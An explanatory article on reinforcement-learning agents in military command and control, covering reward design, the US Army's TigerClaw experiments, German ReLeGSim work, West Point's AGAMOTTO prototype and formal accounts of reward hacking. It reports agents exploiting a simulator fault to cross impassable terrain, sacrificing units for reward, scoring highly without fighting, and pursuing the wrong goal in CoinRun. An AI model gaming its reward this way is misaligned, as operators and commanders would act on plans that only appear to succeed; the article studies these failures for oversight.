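# Human control over reinforcement-learning systems in military command and control

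## Command and control, reinforcement learning and the operator

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The program being trained, called the agent, tries actions and comes to favour those that collect the most reward, a number that its designers assign to outcomes. Researchers working for armed forces, including the U.S. Army, train such agents in simulated battles to plan operations and direct units. Human control over these systems means that people can direct what the agents do and answer for the effects. These people are mainly the operator, who directs or supervises the system or acts on its output during an operation, and the commander, who holds the authority under which the operator works.

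Discussions of military AI often group together systems that work quite differently: agents trained by RL in a simulator; agents built on language models, which learn mainly from text; and the targeting software that armies already use to find and sort possible targets. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) surveyed many types of military systems and concluded that a criticism of one type does not always apply to another. They propose avoiding the word "AI" in such debates as far as possible and naming the system instead.

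### Command, control and the path of a decision

Command means setting the intent and initial conditions of an operation, and control means modifying those conditions as the situation changes. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, point out that these definitions leave open who performs each function and how. An analyst can therefore describe a change, such as a machine taking over a function from a person, without first settling whether doctrine allows it.

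*Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) explains command and control with the example of a heated room. Somebody picks the temperature, which is command. A thermostat turns the heater on below one threshold and off above another, which is control. Control is harder if the person asks for comfort instead of a temperature, because no instrument measures comfort. The designer has to combine physical readings that correlate with comfort, watch whether the occupants sweat, or ask them. A designer who writes a reward for an RL agent also has to choose among such proxies.

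Military commanders mostly pass their intent to people. The U.S. Army's manual on command and control, *ADP 6-0* (2019), describes an approach called mission command, which it traces to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke. The commander issues a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, called the commander's intent, and subordinates use their own judgement within it. The Army takes this approach because no plan covers every possibility and no single person can keep up with the number of decisions that combat demands. Under the same doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility, and remains accountable for what subordinates do with that authority.

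In public demonstrations of the Maven Smart System, a targeting and battle-management platform that Palantir supplies to the U.S. military, software detects possible targets and sorts the options for striking them, while a person chooses and orders the strike. As CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes, a computer-vision model picks out a possible target in a live drone or satellite feed and draws a yellow box around it. The user selects the target, looks at which aircraft or other weapons are near enough to strike it, and can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then chooses one, orders the strike, and follows the result on surveillance feeds.

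Planning is slower. A staff drafts several courses of action, each a plan for using the available forces, and compares them before the commander picks one. Small units plan with far less help, and a U.S. company or platoon leader may have only a few hours to turn an order from above into a plan.

### States, actions, reward and return

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, describes an attempt to give such leaders an RL planner. AGAMOTTO is a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, and it serves well as an example because its parts are few. Like most RL problems, it takes the form of a Markov decision process, which has five ingredients:

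- a set of states S, such as the positions of friendly and enemy soldiers;
- a set of actions A, such as taking a step or firing a weapon;
- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, which the simulator supplies;
- a reward function R(s, a), which scores what happens at each step;
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

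The agent's policy, π(a | s), is the rule by which it chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run through a scenario is a rollout, and the total that the agent earns in it is the discounted return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. An agent with a low discount factor γ has little reason to prepare for distant events. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 5 after 100 steps adds about 1.8 to the return, and the same reward after 500 steps adds about 0.03. With γ at 0.999, the reward after 500 steps still adds about 3.

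Corbett's first task for the agent was "attack to destroy", in which a squad of about ten soldiers has to put an enemy squad of similar size out of action. These are the rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Enemy squad destroyed (ends the run as a success) | +5 |
| Friendly squad destroyed (ends the run as a failure) | −5 |
| Each enemy soldier killed | +0.45 |
| Each friendly soldier killed | −0.50 |
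| Each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 |
| Each decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 |
| Each collision with an obstacle | −0.002 |
| Time runs out after 5,000 steps | 0 |

Without discounting and the small terms for movement and collisions, an agent that destroys the enemy squad but loses nine of its own ten soldiers scores 5 + (10 × 0.45) − (9 × 0.50), or +5. An agent that stays put with everyone alive until time runs out scores zero. Some officers would refuse that exchange in some situations, but whoever wrote the reward table settled the matter before training began.

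An agent's observations limit it as much as its reward does. Corbett's agents receive the coordinates of their own position and of the expected objective. A policy with those inputs cannot respond to a civilian in the street or a shortage of ammunition, because the inputs include neither. The designers also decide which actions the agent can take. In *BVR Sim* (2026), an open simulator for air combat, the agent picks at each decision from 15 changes of heading, 15 of altitude and 9 of speed, and decides whether to fire, which makes 4,050 combinations. By default the simulator's own logic then selects the target and the weapon, so an agent trained on those settings learns when to fire but not how to choose a target.

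Training consists of running the scenario over and over. After each batch of experience, an algorithm adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network so that actions that led to higher returns become more likely. Corbett uses the Soft Actor-Critic algorithm, which also favours varied behaviour so that the agent keeps exploring.

Developers can stop training and freeze the policy. Its weights no longer change, so the same observation always yields the same action probabilities, though rollouts may still differ because the policy can draw its actions at random and the enemy may act differently. Developers can also let the policy keep learning in service, in which case the policy tested in March is not the one in use in June. Madison, Novoseller and colleagues (2024), writing mainly from the Army Research Laboratory, argue in *Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control*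 for planning software that continually improves from accumulated data and user feedback, so that expertise stays in the command post when personnel rotate out.

AGAMOTTO falls between the two. Each mission has its own terrain, enemy and task, so Corbett expects each one to need its own agent, trained on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, with results in under six hours. Even if the policy is frozen when the leader receives it, nobody will have used it before.

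### Rules that people can read and policies that they have to run

Software has supported military decisions since the 1970s. Wood and colleagues recount that the early systems relied on intricate decision trees, to which developers gradually added more domain knowledge. These systems follow explicit rules, of which a thermostat's two thresholds are the simplest case. A planning system, for example, may contain the rule "if the bridge is down and the river is too deep to ford, plan a crossing by boat". An officer can read the rule, disagree with it and have it changed.

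A learned policy has no such lines to read. It consists of weights, often a great many, and none corresponds to a rule that an officer would recognise. Reading the reward function is of limited help, because someone can read all of Corbett's table in a minute and still not know whether the squad will approach through the alleys or across the open ground. Finding out requires running the policy and watching. Richard and colleagues make this point about the large models behind today's language-model agents: developers cannot interpret the internal mechanisms, so evaluators mostly observe how the models respond to selected inputs, and these observations are always incomplete. A deep RL policy is also a neural network and shares the problem, but it has the practical advantage that its developers can rerun it in the simulator as often as time and computing power allow.

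A system with readable rules can still behave badly. In 2003, during the Iraq War, a U.S. Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet. Trabucco and Larsen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control*, count the Patriot's algorithms among the simple military AI of an earlier period and explain that they misclassified the aircraft's manoeuvre as a missile attack. When the rules are written down, an engineer can at least look for the faulty one and correct it.

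### What an agent may do, and where the person stands

An agent can enter C2 in three roles, which differ in how much happens before a person decides anything.

The most modest role for a reinforcement-learning system is to propose courses of action. In its planning mode, AGAMOTTO would take in friendly positions, terrain and the expected enemy, simulate many ways the fight might go, and recommend a plan to the leader, who can discard it. Even this role can move some authority to the machine because, as Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that chooses its own sources of information helps determine what the commander reasons about.

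An agent may also direct units under supervision, issuing movement orders or assigning tasks itself while an operator watches and can stop or correct it. *BVR Sim* agents give such commands to simulated aircraft.

In the third role, the agent acts within delegated authority. The commander sets the intent and limits beforehand, and the agent decides without referring back. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, urges the U.S. military to organise language-model agents this way, as subordinates under commanders. Since 2023 he has tried it himself with dozens of agents, assigned to buy underpriced computer hardware before scalpers do, that keep working when he is out of reach. He admits that this is a hobby, and a bad purchase costs little. He concedes that agents do not become accountable by taking up a post, as people do, so the commander remains responsible for every risk.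 Army doctrine tells commanders to delegate according to a subordinate's capabilities and experience, but experience is harder to judge in an agent than in a human officer.

A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person intervenes. An agent that only proposes plans always has a human in the loop, because no plan is carried out until someone gives the order. Supervised direction can put the human in the loop or on it. Delegated authority puts the human on the loop at most, and nobody can intervene when communications fail.

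The arrangement can change while a system is in service. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, told a conference in October 2026 that all the work of his command's new AI agents still had a human in the loop. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that his staff monitor the agents' performance, retrain them where necessary and gradually give them more autonomy. Neither term settles whether the person has meaningful human control, which is enough involvement to direct a system's effects and answer for them, and what counts as enough is disputed.

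### What armed forces use in late 2026

Targeting software has advanced furthest and already shapes decisions in war. Trabucco and Larsen describe Ukrainian platforms that turn sensor and signal data into targeting suggestions in real time. They also describe two Israeli systems: Gospel, which combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors to inform rapid targeting decisions, and Lavender, which helps identify combatants from patterns of behaviour. Because these systems detect and classify, they provide little evidence of how an agent trained to win simulated battles would behave.

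Agents built on language models are now arriving. On 25 June 2026 the U.S. Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, announced Agent Network. The announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, says the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the U.S. commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America, and the named contractors are Palantir and a newer firm, Lumbra. MeriTalk lists operational planning, predictive targeting and decision-making workflows among its uses. The Department promises rigorous testing and states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". By that description, it has the proposing role.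 The announcement does not explain how the agents were trained.

People outside the programme have voiced doubts. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, who argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, or fragment of text, and must go wrong on tasks that need more computation than its tokens allow. His argument sets a limit on such models but does not establish how close sorting intelligence reports would come to it. A Defense Department intelligence security official raised a more immediate concern, telling Defense One that offices across the Department were enthusiastically building agents and that tracking each one's performance is a major challenge.

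Language-model agents are also trained partly by RL, so they are easy to confuse with agents trained in simulators. A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then adjust it, partly by RL. For ChatGPT, as Madison and colleagues note, human labellers ranked the model's responses from worst to best, and developers turned such rankings into a reward. Many newer models also receive reward for completing tasks that a program can check, such as writing code that passes its tests. The return G applies here as it does to Corbett's squad, but the state is a body of text, the action is the next fragment of text or a call to an outside tool, and the reward comes from such rankings and checks rather than from simulated combat. An operator who wants to change what a language-model agent does can give it an instruction in English, though it may not follow the instruction well. The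 only instruction an operator can give Corbett's agents is the coordinates of the objective.

As far as the public record shows, agents trained by RL in simulators are still at the research stage. The Army Research Laboratory's TigerClaw experiments trained an artificial commander in a simulated battle. AGAMOTTO, as Corbett described it in November 2026, handles one squad against another in a mock village, without vehicles, artillery or aircraft, and a study with human leaders is still to come. Corbett designed it for the Army's Next Generation C2 system, which was itself still under development, although the Army had scheduled a division-scale trial for July. The institutional push is strong. In December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* on plans for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed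 two months earlier, but a new headquarters is not evidence that RL agents direct anything.

No public source appears to show an armed force putting real units under the direction of an agent trained by RL in a simulator, but one may have done so in secret. Richard and colleagues, whose review covers mainly U.S., British and NATO documents, also caution that classified programmes may exist.

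## How an artificial commander is trained: the US Army's TigerClaw experiments

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory trained RL agents, which they called artificial commanders, to direct a simulated brigade-scale attack. Their publications describe what the agents observed, which orders they could give, what earned them reward and how the researchers tested them.

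Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) explain in *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* why the laboratory turned to RL. For decades, American military researchers had built planning aids from hand-written rules, optimisation and game-solving methods. These aids worked once programmers had described a problem precisely, but every new weapon or tactic required slow and expensive rework. An RL agent might learn from simulated experience with little manual programming. There was some encouragement from games, where AlphaStar, an agent from the company DeepMind, had reached the top competitive level at the strategy game StarCraft II. But Goecks and colleagues also cite a RAND study that concluded that real command tasks differ greatly from games, whose fixed rules AI agents regularly exploit.

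### A brigade attack across a wadi

Military experts at the Captain's Career Course at Fort Benning, Georgia, developed the TigerClaw scenario. *First-Year Report of ARL Director's Strategic Initiative (FY20‒23)* (Narayanan, Vindiola and colleagues, 2021) describes the mission. A Blue task force has to cross the Thar Thar Wadi (a dry river bed with few crossing points), destroy the Red force and seize a position called Objective Lion, so that the division's main attack can pass through to the east. Blue has Abrams tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles, artillery, helicopters and drones. Red has T-90 tanks, BMP-2M fighting vehicles, artillery and helicopters.

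RL agents often need millions of simulated steps. The researchers therefore wanted a simulator that ran faster than real time and in many copies at once, varied its conditions, modelled terrain and weapons realistically, and took orders from an outside program. They found none that did all of this, so they adapted StarCraft II and a military planning simulator called OpSim.

| | StarCraft II | OpSim |
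|---|---|---|
| Observations | 20 map images of 64 × 64 cells and 13 other values | 17 values, including position, damage, fuel, ammunition, enemies seen and distance to the goal |
| Actions | Select units, move, patrol, attack a position, do nothing | 12 choices, including moving, halting, changing speed, firing and calling for artillery |
| Reward for combat | +10 for a Red unit destroyed, −10 for a Blue unit destroyed | +0.5 for an enemy damaged and +1.0 for one destroyed; −0.5 and −1.0 for the same harm to friendly units |
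| Reward for position | +10 for crossing the wadi, −10 for retreating back | −0.01 per kilometre from the goal at every step |
| Compared with | Random actions and one human player | A rule-based commander |

### The StarCraft II commander

The researchers redrew the game's map to resemble the real area and replaced its science-fiction icons with standard military symbols. A Siege Tank stood in for armour, a Banshee for aviation and a Marine for infantry. A real company carries a variety of weapons, but most of the game's units have only one. The researchers took weapon ranges from open sources and speeds from the scenario's operations order. They estimated damage and durability, choosing values that would make the fight a challenge for both sides, so the casualty counts from this version depend partly on those estimates.

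Blue's units did not fire, even in self-defence, unless the agent ordered it. Either a script or one of the game's built-in computer players controlled Red, and the agent trained against a computer player.

The agent learned by an actor-critic method, which trains two estimates together. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates V(s), the return that the policy can expect from state s. If Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in that state, the advantage of the action is:

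A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the critic predicts a return of 20 from some position, and sending the tanks across the northern crossing leads to a return of 30. The advantage is about +10, so training makes that order more likely in similar positions. It makes an order that leads to a return of 5 less likely. Twenty copies of the agent gathered experience in parallel. The network also had a memory component, which can carry information from one step to the next, such as where an enemy unit was before it disappeared from view.

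In the test, the trained agent fought 100 rollouts of TigerClaw. A human player fought ten battles against the same kind of computer opponent, and a third commander gave random orders. The agent earned slightly more reward and lost fewer Blue units than the human.

Goecks and colleagues write elsewhere in the same paper that their agents can "significantly outperform" human and doctrine-based baselines. For the human baseline, that claim is stronger than their description of the result, where they call the agent's performance comparable and slightly better. One person's ten battles are weak evidence of how officers in general would do, and neither account gives the player's military experience. The score may also favour the agent, which had trained to maximise it. A player who simply tried to win could have made sensible choices that the score did not reward.

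Two years later, Black and Darken were more cautious, writing in *Scaling intelligent agent combat behaviors through hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2023) that deep RL had yet to reach human-level performance in the long, complex tasks typical of combat simulation.

### The OpSim commander

OpSim, made by the simulation company Cole Engineering Services, connects directly to software that Army command posts use. Staff officers can draw up friendly and enemy plans in that software and have OpSim simulate the resulting battle. An agent trained in OpSim could in principle work from the same plans and maps as the staff, unlike one trained in StarCraft II.

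The OpSim agent takes numbers as input instead of images, so only the StarCraft II version faces the objection raised in Corbett's 2026 paper on AGAMOTTO, the squad-planning prototype from West Point. The paper groups the TigerClaw experiments with agents that learn from a simulator's screen and argues that such training cannot serve a live operation.

Thirty-nine parallel workers collected 212,000 simulated battles in 44 hours. At five hours a battle, these would take more than a century in real time. The researchers then froze the policy at the point in training when Blue's average reward had peaked and ran 100 rollouts. They compared it with a commander that followed rules experts at Fort Benning had written from military doctrine.

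| Average casualties per battle | Rule-based commander | RL commander |
|---|---|---|
| Blue units | about 4 | 0.4 |
| Red units | 5.4 | 8.4 |

The agent achieved this by fighting with only its armour and fighting-infantry companies, which had the Abrams and Bradleys, and keeping vulnerable units away from the enemy. Narayanan and colleagues report that an earlier run of 175,000 battles had ended with Blue losses of about 0.5, so the low figure was not limited to one training run.

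These differences are large, and with 100 rollouts they are unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison is narrow. An officer, unlike a set of doctrinal rules, could notice that the infantry was taking losses and hold it back. The agent was also tested on the same terrain and mission it had trained on over thousands of battles, while the rules had no such chance to improve. The published comparison covers casualties but does not include how often either commander took the objective. The results support the claim that RL can find a better plan than a fixed rulebook for a known battle in a particular simulator. They cannot show how the agent would perform if the enemy had moved a battery or a bridge were gone.

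### What a lost unit was worth

Every reward function sets exchange rates between things a commander cares about, whether or not its designers think of it that way. These rates are easy to work out from the OpSim rewards. The calculations below are illustrations that do not come from the laboratory, and they ignore discounting.

The reward falls by 1.0 for each friendly unit destroyed, and by 0.01 at every step for each kilometre from the goal. Ten steps at 10 km from the goal therefore reduce the reward as much as losing one unit, as do 20 steps at 5 km or 100 steps at 1 km.

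Suppose the agent has two routes. The direct one takes 20 steps at an average distance of 5 km and loses one unit. The detour takes 60 steps at an average distance of 6 km and loses none.

- Direct route: (20 × 5 × 0.01) + 1.0 = 2.0
- Detour: 60 × 6 × 0.01 = 3.6

Because the direct route carries a smaller total penalty, training favours it and the unit is lost. If a designer had set the penalty for a lost unit at 3.0, the direct route's total would be 4.0 and training would favour the detour. The simulated terrain, enemy and weapons are the same in both cases. An officer who sees only the recommended route cannot tell that it depends on this one number.

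The listed rewards also weight every unit equally. The penalty for losing an infantry company of many soldiers is the same as for losing a unit with a few vehicles, and destroying one enemy unit exactly offsets losing one friendly unit.

These figures are only illustrative, because the listed rewards do not fully account for the scores. Blue's average reward reached about 195. *Peering Through the Fog of War* (Park, Logie and colleagues, 2022) describes a later version of the scenario in which each side had 13 units. If damaging and then destroying a unit earned a one-time total of 1.5, eliminating all 13 would earn only 19.5. The simulator may have given some rewards repeatedly or scaled them up, and either would change the rates.

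The discount factor also affects the exchange. Goecks and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Boron and Darken (2020) trained agents to attack a stationary defender on a grid. The attacker could see everything, all its units were alike, and Lanchester models, which are standard equations for attrition, determined the losses. By changing the discount factor, Boron and Darken could make the learned behaviour follow different principles of war, which are doctrinal maxims such as mass (concentrating combat power at the decisive place and time).

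A discount factor can do this. In an invented example, attacking immediately with the forces at hand earns a reward of 6 after 10 steps, while gathering the whole force first earns 10 after 60 steps.

| Discount factor | Attack at once | Gather the force first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 5.9 | 9.4 |

The agent learns to attack piecemeal with the lower discount factor, and to wait and concentrate its forces with the higher one. Engineers often choose this factor to make training stable, and an officer reviewing the rewards might not think to ask about it.

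Narayanan and colleagues planned to bring the StarCraft II rewards closer to the commander's intent in the scenario's orders. The agent would earn reward for keeping units together as teams, for attacking the intended objective as a team, and for behaviour that a military expert would find reasonable. The first two can be measured, but nothing in the simulator measures what an expert would find reasonable.

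### Faults found by watching the agent

In early experiments, the agent exploited a fault in the simulator to send armoured vehicles across terrain that was supposed to be impassable. The fault was serious because much of the difficulty of the TigerClaw attack comes from the shortage of crossing points. A plan that relies on crossing impassable terrain can score very well in the simulator but would fail in a real operation.

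The score doesn't reveal this, because the simulator gives the same reward for reaching the far side whether the vehicles used a crossing or a bug, so the training curve rises either way. Goecks and colleagues report that developers often miss such exploits during training and find them only when they carefully inspect the policy's behaviour afterwards. The researchers consider visualisation tools essential and want better ones. The laboratory's first replays looked so much like a video game that viewers found them distracting, and the team moved to a mixed-reality display with real maps.

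This kind of exploit is a case of specification gaming, in which an agent earns high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The researchers saw a use for it, since an agent that searches for loopholes is also a good way to find faults in a simulator. That helps the people who maintain the simulator, but an officer with a few hours to plan needs somebody to watch the rollouts before anyone trusts the plan.

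Goecks and colleagues were also concerned that the learned policies would sacrifice units if that led to a higher reward at the end of the battle, which a human commander might find unacceptable. This behaviour results from the reward itself, not from a fault in the simulator. The researchers penalised losses to discourage it, but found it hard to balance the penalty against the rewards for other goals.

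Raising the penalty can cause the opposite problem. Park and colleagues observe that an agent rewarded for destroying the enemy and penalized for its own casualties may learn to avoid battle, depending on how the risks and benefits compare. A commander ordered to seize ground cannot use a plan that keeps everyone safe by avoiding battle.

### A million battles in OpSim

By 2022 the laboratory had changed both the observations and the reward. The agent now received 37 values for each of Blue's 13 units, 481 in all, and chose among 14 actions. The reward still rose with enemy losses and fell with friendly ones. It now also penalized units for being away from the objectives in the human-written operation order, and penalized units with no assigned objective for moving. The simulator blocked invalid actions, such as a unit firing before it had properly detected a target.

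One hundred parallel workers ran for two weeks and collected about a million battles. Park and colleagues stopped at four points to watch what the policy did.

At first, the units moved in random directions. After 30,000 battles, the agent had learned to attack with Apache helicopters, but its ground units still failed to reach their goals. After 420,000, a tank company heading for the enemy headquarters was calling in artillery. By 950,000, another tank company was taking a northern route to avoid detection and strike Red's artillery early. Blue now reached its objectives with most of its force intact. The human-written plan had used a different route and timing.

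The northern route shows what such an agent might offer a staff. The planners had not drawn it up, and an officer can look at it on a map and judge whether it makes sense. People chose the objectives, the penalties and the blocked actions, and the agent learned only what earned reward under those choices. Park and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe plans of this kind as free of the human biases that come from personality or limited experience.

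The victory proves little, because Blue was stronger by design, following the rule of thumb that an attacker needs about three times the defender's strength. Red also followed a human-written plan and did not adapt as the agent improved. The casualty statistics cover ten runs of the agent's plan but no matching runs of the human plan for Blue, so they cannot show which plan was better.

Park and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The terrain and equipment barely varied in training, and real conditions would differ from what the agent had experienced, because weather changes the ground and estimates of the enemy contain errors. The agent also had complete knowledge of every friendly unit, which no headquarters has once radios start to fail. It received no reward for maintaining supplies or gathering intelligence. The team was working on agents that generalise better and on splitting the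 single commander into several agents, each with a partial view.

### German experiments with orders in words

Another weakness is that an operator can hardly follow thousands of small movement commands. Engineers at Airbus Defence and Space and officers of the German armed forces addressed this in *AI-Based Military Decision Support Using Natural Language* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2022). They used ReLeGSim, a simulator of battalion-level attacks in which an agent commands several companies. Their first agent chose among 58,000 possible actions at each step. They replaced these with short written orders of up to eight words from a vocabulary of 125, such as "Company 2_110 and Company 2_115 attack left comprehensive Enemy 1". Conventional software then carried out each order.

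An operator can read such an order, judge it and overwrite it in real time. The change also sped up training, with the new agent needing about 38 per cent as many samples as the older one to reach a similar result. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is not quite fair, because the software that carried out the orders did work that the older agent had to learn to do itself.

ReLeGSim can also generate random scenarios, so its agents can train on more than one battlefield, unlike the TigerClaw agents. Rewards are still difficult to write. Möbius and colleagues point out that agents such as AlphaStar win partly by directing every unit in minute detail, which would not carry over to a real battalion. They wanted a strategy that could work in real life, even if it was not the best one in the simulator. They also found that a very detailed reward forces the agent to behave as its designers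 expect, so it never discovers anything new.

The researchers also ran into reward exploitation while training the part of the network that writes orders. Half the training samples had a known correct sentence, and the other half were random data, for which the program could check only whether the resulting sentence was valid. With badly balanced rewards, the network exploited them and did poorly on every sample that had a correct answer. After the researchers rebalanced the rewards, it wrote valid sentences almost every time.

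A year later, the group let the operator set the priority. *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that receives the operator's priority as text, alongside the map and the tables of forces. The agent is command-conditioned, meaning that it is trained to change its behaviour according to a command in its input. Each priority has its own reward. During training, the program repeatedly picks a priority at random and gives the agent the reward for that priority, so the agent learns to match its behaviour to the text.

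The researchers show how one policy fights under two priorities. When the priority is to attack as quickly as possible, the policy rushes the enemy while still trying to win. It moves differently when the priority is to keep its own losses low, and the researchers judge this the better strategy in most cases. The operator can also change the priority during a battle, for example from moving unseen to destroying all enemy forces.

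This partly solves the problem of the fixed trade-off, because the operator can choose among several built-in settings for how heavily a lost unit counts. The evidence so far is two example battles, with no data on how often the agent follows the chosen priority or what happens when that priority is hard to achieve. An operator who wants something that training did not cover, such as sparing a particular bridge, has no reason to expect the agent to follow that instruction. The researchers thought that firm boundaries, such as no-go areas, would require changes to the simulation itself.

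### AGAMOTTO's high scores without a fight

The TigerClaw agents trained for days on a supercomputer, while Corbett limited himself to one desktop machine and six hours. He trained agents for the "attack to destroy" task in five ways, each of which took two and a half to four hours.

| Training variant | Average reward | Enemies killed per run | Friendly losses per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.75 | 0 | 0 |
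| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Shorter horizon | 8.66 | 0 | 0 |
| No reward for individual kills or losses | 2.04 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The mission's sole purpose was to destroy an enemy squad, but the variant with the highest reward killed nobody. The only variant that killed anyone scored 2.04, which is not directly comparable with the other scores because Corbett had removed some of the rewards.

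Corbett's explanation is that the agents settled too early on a locally optimal policy, one that small changes would not improve even though a quite different policy would do better. His reward table suggests how this might happen. An agent makes one decision per step and receives 0.002 for each decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy, so it can collect up to 10 over 5,000 steps without firing a shot. Destroying all ten enemy soldiers without loss earns 9.5, excluding movement rewards, and ends the run. Movement rewards alone would produce a score of 8.66 after about 4,330 decisions that bring the squad closer. This is an inference from the arithmetic that watching the rollouts would confirm or refute.

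A developer who looked only at the reward would have picked an agent that failed at its task. Corbett noticed the failure because he also counted kills. He concludes that reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to produce plans quickly enough for tactical leaders.

He proposes to start from the plan that the leader has already made. One method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), trains a second network to tell the leader's moves from the agent's, and rewards the agent for moves that this network mistakes for the leader's. Another, advantage-weighted actor-critic (AWAC), keeps the mission's rewards and learns more from some example actions than from others, in proportion to:

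exp(A(s, a) / λ)

Here A is the advantage, as in the TigerClaw training, and λ controls how much more the better actions count. With λ at 1, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with an advantage of zero. The agent can therefore copy the good parts of the leader's plan and still improve on the rest.

Corbett has tested neither method. Park and colleagues had considered a similar shortcut for TigerClaw but rejected it because an agent that starts from a human plan is less likely to find something like the northern route. GAIL carries a further risk for a leader in a hurry because it rewards the agent for resembling the plan, so the agent would also learn the plan's mistakes.

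## Why trained behaviour departs from what operators expect

A TigerClaw agent drove armour over ground that should have stopped it, and most of Corbett's agents scored well without killing any enemies. Agents can depart from expectations for different reasons, and each needs its own fix. The reward may leave out something the commander wanted, or it may be correct while the agent learns to pursue something else. The battlefield may differ from the simulator, or an enemy may search for situations that the policy handles badly. Chance in training, or contact with other agents, may also produce behaviour that nobody designed.

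### Rewards that leave something out

Suppose a commander wants a platoon to take a ridge, keep a bridge standing and hold a supply road open, and values all three equally, but the designer rewards the agent only for taking the ridge. Training then gives the agent no reason to spare the bridge, and if demolishing it makes the ridge slightly easier to take, the agent will tend to learn to demolish it. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, also known as specification gaming.

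Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let J_true(π) be the expected return of policy π under a reward that captures what people want, and J_proxy(π) its expected return under the reward that the designers wrote. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which:

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

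Changing from π to π′ then improves the score and worsens the result.

Their example is a robot that cleans three rooms, but the same arithmetic applies to the platoon's three tasks of taking the ridge, saving the bridge and saving the road. If each task is worth 1 to the commander but only the ridge earns reward, a plan that takes the ridge and loses the other two scores 1 and is worth 1. A plan that saves the bridge and the road but misses the ridge scores 0 and is worth 2. The reward is hackable because the plan with the higher score is worth less to the commander. Rewarding the bridge as well removes the problem, even though the road still earns nothing, because no plan with a strictly higher score is then worth less.

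That holds only when each task is certain to succeed or fail. Suppose one plan has a 60 per cent chance of taking the ridge and achieves nothing else, while another has a 50 per cent chance of taking the ridge and is sure to hold the road. If each objective is worth 1, a reward that counts the ridge and the bridge but not the road scores the first plan higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, although their true values are 0.6 and 1.5.

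Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. Across all policies, including those that choose at random, two reward functions are always hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank every policy in the same order. The reason is that expected return is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

F(s, a) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s. The total reward is the sum of these counts, weighted by the reward for each action in each state. Two reward functions weight the same counts differently. Unless they rank every trade-off between counts the same way, some change in behaviour raises the total under one and lowers it under the other.

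The theorem is less alarming than it looks, because it shows only that a bad exchange exists somewhere among all possible policies, and training may never reach it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes this objection: knowing that two rewards are hackable does not show whether the trained policy performs well or badly. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative. As evidence of how often the problem occurs, they cite experiments by Pan and others, who wrote flawed rewards for nine settings and found that training exploited the flaw in five. They also describe cases in which the true reward rose with the written one for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the written one kept rising, so a developer who checked the behaviour before the collapse would have seen nothing wrong.

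*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition closer to the question a headquarters would ask. It starts from a reference policy, such as the way people already do the job. A designer picks a proxy because it tracks the real aim under that ordinary behaviour, as average speed tracks commuting time when people drive normally. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse by the true reward than the reference policy does:

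J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

In the traffic example, the trained policy did worse than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

For an army, the reference could be the plan that its staff would have written anyway. The TigerClaw agents received no reward for maintaining supplies, so a fair comparison with a staff plan would include the fuel and ammunition left at the end. Somebody still has to judge both plans on everything that matters, including whatever the reward left out. Designers can add some of the missing considerations as constraints on training, but only those they have thought of.

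### The right reward and the wrong goal

Even when the reward is exactly right, trained behaviour can depart from what operators expect. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the obstacles skilfully.

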